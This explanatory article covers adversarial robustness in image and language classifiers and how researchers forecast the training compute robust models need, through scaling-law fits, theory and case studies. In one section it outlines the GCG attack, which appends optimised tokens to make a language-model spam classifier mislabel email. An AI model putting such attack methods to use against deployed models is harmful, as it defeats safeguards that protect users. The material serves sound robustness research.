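# Forecasting the compute needed for adversarially robust machine-learning models

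## What is adversarial robustness, and what would a compute forecast predict?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Ordinary test scores are a poor measure of it, since a network that labels photographs almost perfectly can mislabel nearly all of them after changes too small for a person to notice. More than a decade of work has reduced this problem but not solved it. Larger models and longer training have helped, so researchers have begun to estimate how much computation a given level of robustness would take by fitting curves to the results of training runs of different sizes and extrapolating.

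Researchers discovered the problem in image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the small change to an image that would most increase a network's error. They found that a barely visible change was enough to make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. Researchers call an input altered this way, within stated limits, an adversarial example.

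The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and that surveys such as *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reprint. They shifted each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, in whichever direction raised the network's error, and the network labelled the result a gibbon. They explain that if a model multiplies *n* inputs by weights of average size *m* and adds up the results, shifting every input by a small amount *ε* in the harmful direction moves the total by *εmn*. Even a tiny colour image has thousands of inputs, so very small shifts can add up to a large change.

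Language models have the same weakness. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained language models to tell spam from ordinary email, then attacked them by adding ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a message. In one example, an automated notice about a failed download ends with added text including "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched". A reader would still recognise it as a legitimate, if garbled, email. The attack, called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), starts with arbitrary tokens and repeatedly replaces one at a time to push the classifier towards the wrong label.

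### Threat models and scores

Neither example means much without limits on the attacker. An attacker who may repaint the whole picture can turn the panda into an actual gibbon, and the model is right to call it one. The threat model specifies what an attacker may change and know. In the most studied version for images, the attacker may change every colour value of every pixel by up to a fixed amount and has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In the email example, the attacker may add a fixed number of tokens but cannot change the rest of the message.

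Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Under the strict definition in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023), an input counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every change the threat model permits. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers run a particular attack and count the inputs the model still classifies correctly. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack could lower it but not raise it.

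The bound can be very loose. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a defence from a leading security conference whose accuracy rose to nearly 100% under attack when its inventors tested it. Carlini changed one character in the code to make the attack search in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%. A robust accuracy figure therefore means little unless the attack is named.

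Work on language models mostly uses the attack success rate instead. This is the share of inputs that the model fails on under attack, out of those it handled correctly before. Howe and colleagues leave out the inputs that the model already got wrong because those mistakes might reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. For a classifier, it is easy to convert one measure into the other. A model with 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images and 73.71% under attack gets about 26% of the attacked images wrong. Its attack success rate is about 21%, which is the 19.97 points of accuracy lost divided by the original 93.68.

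### Training against the worst case

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs that are attacked afresh as training goes on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

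In the formula, *x* is an input, *y* its correct label, *δ* a change from the permitted set *S*, and *θ* the model's parameters. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner "max" finds the permitted change to each input that increases the loss most. The outer "min" adjusts the parameters to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible. If training could bring that average close to zero, almost no permitted change would fool the model.

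Nobody knows how to solve the inner problem exactly for a neural network, so researchers approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random permitted change to the image. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, and moves every value a small fixed step in the direction that increases it. It sets any value that passes the limit back to the limit, then repeats the cycle. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of 2/255 each within a limit of 8/255, so four steps in the same direction can take a pixel from its original value to the limit. Training on the attacked images changes the model's parameters, so the next batch needs a new search, and these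 repeated searches account for much of the extra compute used in adversarial training.

Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD is a good stand-in for the true worst case by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out rare, isolated changes to an image that raise the loss far more.

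### The standard image test

Most forecasts concern CIFAR-10, a small benchmark of colour photographs, each 32 pixels on a side and belonging to one of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its test set has 10,000 images. In the standard version of the attack, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of the colour range, or about 3%. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so this is eight steps up or down.

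The usual attack under these rules is AutoAttack, which combines four existing or adapted methods and was introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Two are versions of PGD that need no manual tuning. The others are FAB, which searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients and so still works when a defence has made them useless. The settings are the same for every model, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by the resulting accuracy, and replaces the AutoAttack figure with a lower one when someone has found a stronger attack on a particular model.

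An ordinary network on the leaderboard classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The model of Mądry and colleagues, from a paper presented in 2018, gets 44.04% of attacked images right. The best entry had reached 71.07% by 2023, and in 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues raised that to 73.71%, which is still the top score. Without attacks, the test is close to solved, as the best ordinary classifier scores 99.50%, according to Bunzel (2026) in *VanillaBench*. The best defended model misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images, and its accuracy on unaltered images is nearly six points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

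Bunzel counted 98 defended models on the leaderboard under this threat model, none of them from later than 2024. One of them, MeanSparse, is a modified version of the top model. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the modification, and RobustBench ranks it second. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 74.97% under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), using a different type of network from the one that dominates the rankings. That is higher than MeanSparse's 73.10%, but it has not had the same public scrutiny as the leaderboard's entries. All of these figures probably overstate robustness slightly. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, also from 2025, describes an attack that succeeded more often than AutoAttack across 105 robust models.

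### Scaling laws, forwards and backwards

Would more computation close the gap? To answer that, one needs a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to the compute, model size or data behind it. In its simplest form, for compute, it reads

$$L = E + \frac{A}{C^{k}}$$

*C* is the compute spent on training, which researchers count in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The term *A/C^k* is the part of the loss that more compute removes, where *A* sets its size and *k* sets how quickly it shrinks. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, call these two parts the reducible and the irreducible loss, and fitted the formula to models of images, video and mathematics problems. Their experiments included no attacks on the models, but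 robustness researchers later borrowed the same curve shape.

If *E* is zero, then log *L* = log *A* − *k* log *C*, which is a straight line with slope −*k*. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. Henighan and colleagues' fit for language has no irreducible term and gives a *k* of 0.048, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about a tenth.

If *E* is above zero, the reducible part still follows a straight line, but the total cannot fall below *E*, so its curve flattens. The fit for 32-by-32-pixel images has *E* = 2.21 and *k* = 0.1. Increasing compute tenfold from about 10^20 operations reduces the reducible loss by a fifth but the total loss by only about 1%.

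Far above the floor, the two kinds of curve look almost alike. Runs that lie on a straight line therefore do not establish that *E* is zero, because they may have been too small to show the bend. Henighan and colleagues had this problem with language, where they could not meaningfully estimate the floor even from the largest models of the time. In adversarial training, *L* is a loss on attacked inputs, and a floor under that loss implies a ceiling on robust accuracy that the fitted curve approaches but never passes. Any forecast depends heavily on whether such a ceiling exists and where it is.

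A compute forecast reads the curve backwards. Instead of putting in a budget and reading off a loss, one chooses a target loss *L\** and solves for the compute:

$$C = \left(\frac{A}{L^{*}-E}\right)^{1/k}$$

No amount of compute can reach a target loss at or below *E*. Above *E*, the required compute depends heavily on the exponent 1/*k*. If *k* is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much compute. The exponent also magnifies small errors. Henighan and colleagues obtained two estimates of *E* for those 32-pixel images, 2.21 from the fit to compute and 2.20 from the fit to model size. For a target loss of 2.26, switching between these estimates changes the required compute sixfold if the rest of the formula stays the same.

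Bartoldson and colleagues made this kind of calculation for CIFAR-10, with a more elaborate formula. They estimate that matching human performance under attack, about 90% robust accuracy, would take roughly 10^30 operations. Their own record-setting model reached about 74% with a little over 10^21. The higher accuracy target accounts for most of the difference in compute.

The forecast also depends on the threat model. Wu and colleagues' network scores 74.97% under the usual limit on the change to each pixel. They also trained the same type of network against an attacker with a limit on the overall size of the change instead (an ℓ2 distance of 0.5), and it scored 86.06% on the same images. A target of 80% would already be met under the overall limit but missed by about five points under the per-pixel limit.

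A compute forecast also depends on the training recipe. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reanalyses the spam classifiers of Howe and colleagues and measures how much compute, including the search for attacks, it takes to reduce GCG's success rate to 10%. Models trained against GCG reached that target. No model trained against a weaker attack, which adds random tokens, reached it at any size, so the experiment gives no compute figure to extrapolate from for that recipe.

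The forecast also depends on how much compute the attacker uses. Howe and colleagues found that GCG's success rate rises smoothly with attack compute, even against adversarially trained models. The 10% target in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* is for 128 rounds of search, so a defence that only just meets it would probably miss it against an attacker who runs more rounds.

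## Why does making a model robust take more compute?

Training a robust model takes more compute because each training step includes a search for an attack, the model needs more examples to learn from, and it probably needs more parameters. The operations in each step are easy to count. There are theorems about how much data and how large a model robustness requires, but they concern simplified problems and do not translate directly into operation counts.

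### The cost of one training step

An ordinary training step starts with a forward pass, in which the network computes its outputs for a batch of images. A backward pass then computes gradients, working from the loss back through the layers. It takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, because each layer needs one gradient for its inputs and another for its weights. The whole step therefore takes about as much compute as three forward passes.

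Bartoldson and colleagues measured the compute for one step of their adversarial training as equal to 27 forward passes, nine times that of an ordinary training step. Most of it goes to the attack, which takes ten steps of PGD. Each PGD step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, but the attack changes only the image, so it can skip the gradients for the weights. That halves the compute for the backward pass, making it equal to one forward pass, so the ten steps come to 20. One more pass records the network's output on the unaltered image, which the attack uses as a reference. The other six come from the loss function, TRADES.

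TRADES stands for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization". Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting the errors under attack into two kinds. A network gets some images wrong even without an attack. It gets others right, but they lie so close to the boundary between two labels that a permitted change can push them across. The loss has a term for each kind of error. In the form that Debenedetti and colleagues give, it is

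$$\ell(f(x),\,y)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here *f(x)* is the network's output for image *x*. The left-hand term measures the error on the unaltered image. The right-hand term measures how far a permitted change to the image can move the output. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number *β* sets the balance between the two terms, and Bartoldson and colleagues set it to 5.

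Training must balance accuracy on unaltered inputs against robustness because the two can conflict. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are points on a line, and the correct label alternates between strips of width *ε*. An attacker can move a point by up to *ε*, so a strip with the other label is always within reach. A classifier that labels every unaltered point correctly therefore fails on every point under attack, while one that always gives the same answer is right half the time, with or without an attack.

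TRADES compares the attacked image with the original, so the network has to process both. This takes two forward passes, then a backward pass over twice the usual number of images, which uses as much compute as four forward passes. A more efficient program could reuse the output on the original image and save one of the 27 passes.

Debenedetti and colleagues count compute differently. Their software could not measure backward passes, so they assumed that each one, including those inside the attack, takes as much compute as two forward passes. A PGD step then counts as three forward passes instead of two, and the same recipe would count as 37. Compute figures from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, but a difference of about a third matters little in a forecast that covers many powers of ten.

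### From passes to operations

For language models, researchers usually estimate training compute as 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. In a forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes two operations, and a training step costs three forward passes. For their image classifiers, Bartoldson and colleagues use

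$$C \approx 7822\,N D$$

with *D* counted in images. The rule was never more than 1% off in over 9,000 measurements from their training runs.

Most of the 1,300-fold gap in compute between the two rules has nothing to do with robustness. These classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small grid of weights at many positions across the image, so a single forward pass uses each weight many times.

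WideResNet-70-16, a network common in this research, is a good check on the rule. It has 267 million parameters, and Debenedetti and colleagues put one forward pass at 77.6 billion operations. That is about 291 operations per parameter, compared with two per token for a language model. Multiplying by 27 passes gives roughly 7,850 operations per parameter, within half a percent of the rule. The 291 follows from the network's three stages, which work on grids of 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and 8 by 8 positions. Each stage has about four times as many parameters as the one before, so the network applies an average weight at about 146 positions, with a multiplication and an addition at each.

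So the factor of 1,300 is the product of about 145 from reusing weights and nine from adversarial training. Ordinary training of the same networks would take about 870*ND* operations. The record-setting model has 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images in training, which takes 1.4 × 10^21 operations under the 7822*ND* rule. The same run without attacks would have taken about 1.6 × 10^20.

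### Why robustness needs more data

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so 500 million is 10,000 times as many. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) give a theoretical reason why training a robust model might require so many. They construct a problem in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes many more.

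Each input in their problem is a list of *d* numbers. Inputs of one class scatter around a point *θ*, and inputs of the other class around −*θ*. Each coordinate of *θ* is typically about 1 in size, while the random noise on it is about *d*^(1/4) times a small constant. With thousands of coordinates, the noise hides the signal in any single one, but a classifier can add up the weak evidence from all of them. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a classifier using the coordinates of a single labelled example as its weights almost always has an error of at most 1%.

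But these weights consist mostly of noise, which an attacker can exploit. As with the altered panda, many small shifts add up. With *d* weights of size *d*^(1/4), moving every coordinate by *ε* in the harmful direction shifts the classifier's total by about *εd*^(5/4), while the signal is about *d*. Averaging *n* examples reduces both the noise in the weights and the attacker's shift by a factor of √*n*, so the signal is larger than the shift once *n* exceeds roughly *ε*²√*d*.

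This rough argument gives nearly the right answer. Schmidt and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed for robustness lies between two bounds:

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}$$

The theorem leaves the constants *c* and *c′* unspecified. With fewer examples than the lower bound, every learning method has an error rate of nearly one half under attack, no better than always giving the same answer. This is because the examples do not contain enough information about *θ*. The attacker does not need to know which algorithm the learner used, because one fixed change for each class, computed from the same examples, works against all of them.

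For a CIFAR-10 image *d* is 3,072, and for an ImageNet photograph at the usual size it is 150,528. If real images behaved like this problem, the larger ones would need about seven times as many examples for the same *ε*, but they may not behave this way. In a second problem by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is either +1 or −1, like a pixel that is either black or white. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough even for robustness. Classifiers without this rounding step still need many examples.

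The results on the two constructed problems fit what the same researchers saw on real images. Adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. A network trained against PGD on CIFAR-10 correctly classified almost all its training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images. It classified 87% of the test images correctly without an attack, so it was mostly the robustness that failed to carry over to new images. The researchers also used a collection of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, which was large enough to show where accuracy stops improving with more data. Ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under PGD did.

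The extra examples do not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the error under attack into an accuracy part and a stability part, much as TRADES does. Only the accuracy part depends on the correct label. The stability part is about whether the output stays the same when the image changes, which a model can learn from unlabelled images. They report gains on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from training this way.

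Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, and more data will not necessarily restore it. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) studied the same two kinds of simple problem, with bell-curve noise and with two-valued coordinates. They prove that more data can widen the gap between a robust model's error on unaltered inputs and a standard model's, and they work out when, if ever, that gap starts to shrink.

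### Why robustness needs larger models

A robust model's output should not change much when its input changes slightly. Mathematicians measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a model with too few parameters cannot both fit its training data closely and have a small Lipschitz constant. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how closely the model fits, their law is

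$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{n d}{p}}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples, *d* the number of dimensions in each, and *p* the number of parameters.

The original CIFAR-10 training set has *n* = 50,000 and *d* = 3,072. By the classical rule of thumb, a model can fit 50,000 labels with about 50,000 parameters. The law gives such a model a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55. The minimum falls to about 5.5 with 5 million parameters and to 1 with around 150 million, or *nd*. Halving this minimum takes four times as many parameters.

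The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, each +1 or −1. In many high-dimensional spaces, a function that changes slowly has nearly the same value almost everywhere, a property called isoperimetry. Such a function is unlikely to give +1 for half the examples and −1 for the other half. The chance that a given function with Lipschitz constant *L* fits all *n* labels is at most about e^(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent roughly e^*p* distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithms. For any of them to have a real chance of fitting the labels, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges into the law.

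The theorem applies only when the inputs come from a distribution with isoperimetry, or a mixture of such distributions, and the parameters are not enormous. The labels must also contain some noise, and the model must fit the training data better than that noise should allow, which means it has memorised some of the noise. Without noise, a small smooth function might fit the training data perfectly, so the theorem would not imply a minimum model size.

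Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers more kinds of data, as well as models with several outputs, which include most classifiers. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses a case that Bubeck and Sellke left open, in which the weights can be any size.

Bubeck and Sellke also compare their law with experiments, though they call this discussion "highly speculative". Mądry and colleagues had trained networks of different sizes on MNIST's 60,000 digits. Accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. To calculate *nd* for MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke take *d* to be an effective dimension between 15 and 150 instead of the 784 pixels in each image, because real digits vary in far fewer independent ways.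 This gives 1 to 10 million parameters, which overlaps the top of the observed range. The classical rule gives around 10,000 to 100,000, which is below that range.

For ImageNet, which has 14 million images of about 200,000 values each, Bubeck and Sellke's law gives 10 to 100 billion parameters if the effective dimension is roughly 100 times smaller than the number of values per image. Robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion, so they may have been too small. But the paper also cites a published estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is about 40, which would lower the requirement to roughly 600 million parameters. Some of those networks already had that many. Bubeck and Sellke argue that the scale of the data can make the relevant dimension larger than such estimates, but nobody has measured it, so the ImageNet figure is best treated as an illustration of the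 law and not as a forecast.

Having enough parameters does not make a model robust on new images, either. Bubeck and Sellke show that their bound is nearly the best possible by describing a smooth function with *n*(*d* + 1) parameters that fits all the training data. The function stores every training example, returns its label for nearby inputs, and fades to zero further away, so it would be useless on a photograph unlike any it had stored. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a milder form of this problem, since it was robust on its training images but not on others.

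Neither result sets a minimum for training compute. Schmidt and colleagues give a lower bound on the number of examples. It applies even to a learner with unlimited computing power, so it does not determine how much compute a learner with enough examples would need. Bubeck and Sellke give a lower bound on the number of parameters, but their theorem does not establish whether training would find the smooth function or how many steps that would take. Inserting both minimums into 7822*ND* would give a product with little meaning, because one theorem concerns errors on new inputs and the other concerns the fit to training examples. Bubeck and Sellke also point out that their law does not apply if developers stop training before the model starts to fit the noise. The theorems are good evidence that robustness tends to need more data and larger models, but researchers have to fit curves to actual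 training runs to find how fast robust accuracy rises with compute.

### A geometric explanation

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a reason the problem is so hard to solve. They define a network's perceptual manifold for cats as the set of all possible images that the network would label "cat" with more than 90% confidence. Most of these images look like random noise, and people would see a cat in only a tiny fraction of them.

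To measure the set, they started from images of pure noise and adjusted each one until the network was 90% confident that it showed a cat. They then used a measure called the participation ratio to calculate how many independent directions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies exponentially more images as cats than people do.

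A set that extends in nearly every direction is close to nearly every point. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this for a simplified case, a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid inside a *D*-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is about (*D* − *d*)/6, plus a correction for the ellipsoid's limited extent. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. By this account, a small change can make a network classify a photograph of a dog as a cat because nearly every image is close to one the network classifies as a cat.

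The simplified case does not fully explain adversarial examples, because an attacker who may change each value by 8/255 can move an image by a squared distance of at most about 3, far less than 50. The evidence from real networks is stronger. Salvatore and colleagues examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from zero to the leaderboard's record. The more robust networks had sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those sets, while for the least robust networks the measured distance approached zero. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's sets filled more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while photographs of one class varied in about 20.

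Even for the most robust networks, the set of images assigned to a class had about 250 dimensions on CIFAR-10, compared with about 10 for photographs. In the few cases where a robust network's set came closer to 10, some of the images generated from noise began to look like real dogs or horses.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that nobody will solve adversarial examples without shrinking these sets to something like human size. That may be right, but the tests show a correlation, and adversarial training could improve robustness and shrink the sets without one causing the other. Some of the measured shrinkage may also come from the 90% threshold. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident in the test images they get right, while ordinary networks often exceed 95%, so the threshold picks out an unusually extreme set of images for a robust network. The paper gives no estimate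 of how much compute it would take to reduce the dimension further. Its result does suggest that the best current models are still far from human perception by a measure other than accuracy, which makes it less likely that a modest amount of extra training would close the gap.

### Cheaper forms of adversarial training

Much research has tried to reduce the compute used to search for attacks. This can cut the compute for each training step by at most a factor of nine, provided the faster method needs as much data and as large a model. A ninefold saving would lower a forecast of 10^30 operations only to about 10^29, but it can make an experiment possible for a laboratory with a few graphics cards.

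An early method, introduced by Shafahi, Xu and colleagues in *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), avoids separate passes for the attack by using one backward pass to update both the weights and the attack. This works because the backward pass that updates the weights can also produce the gradient for the image with almost no extra computation. To let the attack build up over several steps, the method trains on the same batch several times in a row, and it goes through the whole dataset proportionally fewer times to keep the total number of training steps the same. With eight repeats, training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for adversarial training with seven PGD steps.

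The model trained with less compute was about as robust as the one trained with more, with 46.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack compared with 45.8%. Training on each batch many times before moving on reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 91.5% with two repeats to 83.9% with ten. But two repeats gave only 33.9% accuracy under the same attack.

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to an even simpler method, training against a single attack step like the one that produced the panda example. Researchers had dismissed it because networks trained that way failed under PGD. Wong and colleagues found that it works if the attack starts from a random permitted change to the image instead of the original image. They also used two techniques that speed up ordinary training, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and lower-precision arithmetic. Their network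 reached 45% accuracy under PGD after six minutes of training. The original code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware, with a different network.

Most of that nearly 800-fold saving came from speed-ups other than the single attack step. When Wong and colleagues applied the same speed-ups to seven-step PGD training, it reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so using a single step cut training time by a factor of less than three. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) reports a similar ratio, with 20 million backward passes for single-step training and 80 million for seven-step PGD. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, going from ten attack steps to one would reduce the compute for a TRADES training step from 27 forward passes to nine.

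Wong and colleagues also compared the methods in longer runs on CIFAR-10, using the same network and speed-ups. They tested each model with a 50-step PGD attack from ten random starting points.

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step of 8/255, starting from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Single step of 10/255, random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
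| Single step of 16/255, random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free" training, eight repeats | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Seven-step PGD is the slowest of these but gives the most robust model, by more than four points. A method that looks as good as seven-step PGD at a target of 45% may therefore never reach a higher target. Wong and colleagues' published fast-trained model scores 43.21% under AutoAttack, about 30 points below the current record, though the record also depends on far more data and a much larger network.

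The two zeros in the table are examples of what Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the single-step attack it trains on without becoming robust to anything else. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a newer fast method, describes how accuracy under PGD drops to zero within a few passes through the data while accuracy under the single-step attack rises sharply. Someone who tested only with the training attack would think the model was improving. To prevent this, Wong and colleagues periodically run PGD on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy under it collapses. For the 16/255 step in the table, this produced a model with 40.38% accuracy under PGD.

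Six years later, researchers are still working on the same failure. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), a comparison of fast methods, calls it "a central obstacle". *SORA* surveys remedies such as adding more randomness to the attack, penalising the network when the attack behaves abnormally, and adjusting the attack's step size during training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) warns that many of the fast methods can still collapse. They are therefore risky for very large runs, where saving compute would matter most, unless developers keep spending compute on regular checks with a stronger attack.

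## How do researchers turn past training runs into a compute forecast?

Turning training runs into a compute forecast takes seven steps:

1. Train many models that differ in size, amount of data and training recipe.
2. Count the operations in each training run.
3. Keep only the best result at each compute level, since a run with a poor recipe understates what that much compute can achieve.
4. Choose a formula for how performance changes with compute.
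5. Find the constants that bring the formula closest to the results.
6. Test the formula on larger runs that played no part in the fit.
7. Put in the target and solve for the compute.

For the third step, some researchers divide the compute range into bins and take the best model in each. Bartoldson and colleagues instead compared the training curves of eight models of different sizes, each trained on up to five amounts of data, and took the lowest loss at each level of compute.

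Such details can change the answer, and many papers omit them. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws. Only 28 describe how the researchers fitted the curve, and 15 do not explain how they counted operations or parameters. Among those that report the number of data points, most used fewer than 50. The survey also recounts that two groups disagreed about how to divide extra compute for language models between a larger model and more data. Later researchers traced the disagreement mainly to training settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, and to which parameters each group had counted.

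### A worked case with 320 models

Debenedetti and colleagues applied most of this procedure to CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets of four sizes, from 36 million to 266 million parameters, and varied five other parts of the recipe:

- The loss was either the original adversarial training loss or TRADES.
- The attack used in training had 1, 2, 5, 7 or 10 steps of PGD.
- Training lasted for 100 passes through the data, or for 400 passes with a running average of the weights.
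- The activation function, which each layer applies to its outputs, was either ReLU or the smoother GELU.
- The training data either did or did not include a million synthetic images.

These options make 320 combinations, and they trained 320 models, using more than 10,000 GPU hours. Their operation count includes the attacks but not generating the synthetic images, which they considered negligible because many runs can share the images.

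The runs covered two powers of ten in compute. Debenedetti and colleagues divided this range into 19 equal bins, took the highest accuracy under AutoAttack in each bin, and fitted a power law to the 19 results:

$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times C^{\,0.01}$$

*C* is training compute, and accuracy is in percent. The accuracy exponent, 0.01, sets how fast robust accuracy grows with compute. The fit has an *R*² of 0.76, so the formula accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the 19 results.

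The paper does not give the unit of *C*, but it is probably trillions of operations. The researchers count about 6 × 10^19 operations for their largest runs. With *C* in trillions of operations, the formula gives about 61% for those runs, close to the 60.14% scored by the best of the 320 models. With *C* in single operations, it would give about 80%, so that cannot be the unit. The choice of unit does not affect comparisons between budgets.

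With an exponent of 0.01, accuracy grows very slowly with compute. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which lifts 60% to about 61.4%. That tenfold increase also uses about nine times the electricity, according to a second fit in the same paper. The increase in compute needed to reach a higher target is the ratio of target accuracy to current accuracy, raised to the power 1/0.01, or 100. Going from 60% to 70% therefore takes (70/60)^100, or about 5 million, times the compute, and reaching 90% takes 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17, times the compute.

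These multiples are far less certain than they look, because the paper gives the exponent to only one digit. The fitted value could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.015, and across that range the multiple for reaching 70% runs from about 30,000 to more than 20 trillion. Debenedetti and colleagues concluded that scaling compute is not an effective or efficient way to gain robustness. Their runs support that for the recipes they tried, but a model that set a record the following year did much better than the formula implies.

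### How much depends on the recipe

Debenedetti and colleagues also used the 320 runs to find which training choices mattered most. They trained a separate statistical model on 70% of the runs to predict AutoAttack accuracy from the recipe alone, and it predicted the remaining 30% accurately. The most useful predictors were whether the recipe included synthetic data, which loss it used, and how many parameters the model had. In runs without synthetic data, results varied widely with the loss and with whether training averaged the weights. Those choices mattered less, and model size mattered more, when the recipe included synthetic data.

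Accuracy also rose faster with compute when the models were trained with synthetic data. A formula with compute as its only input cannot capture this, because it counts an operation on a new image the same as one on an image the model has already seen many times. To fix this, Bartoldson and colleagues later added the amount and quality of the training data to their formula.

Another group had already reported 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack for one of the recipes. Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92% with the same settings, and checking their code, architecture and settings did not explain the difference. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the gain their formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute, which is less than three points.

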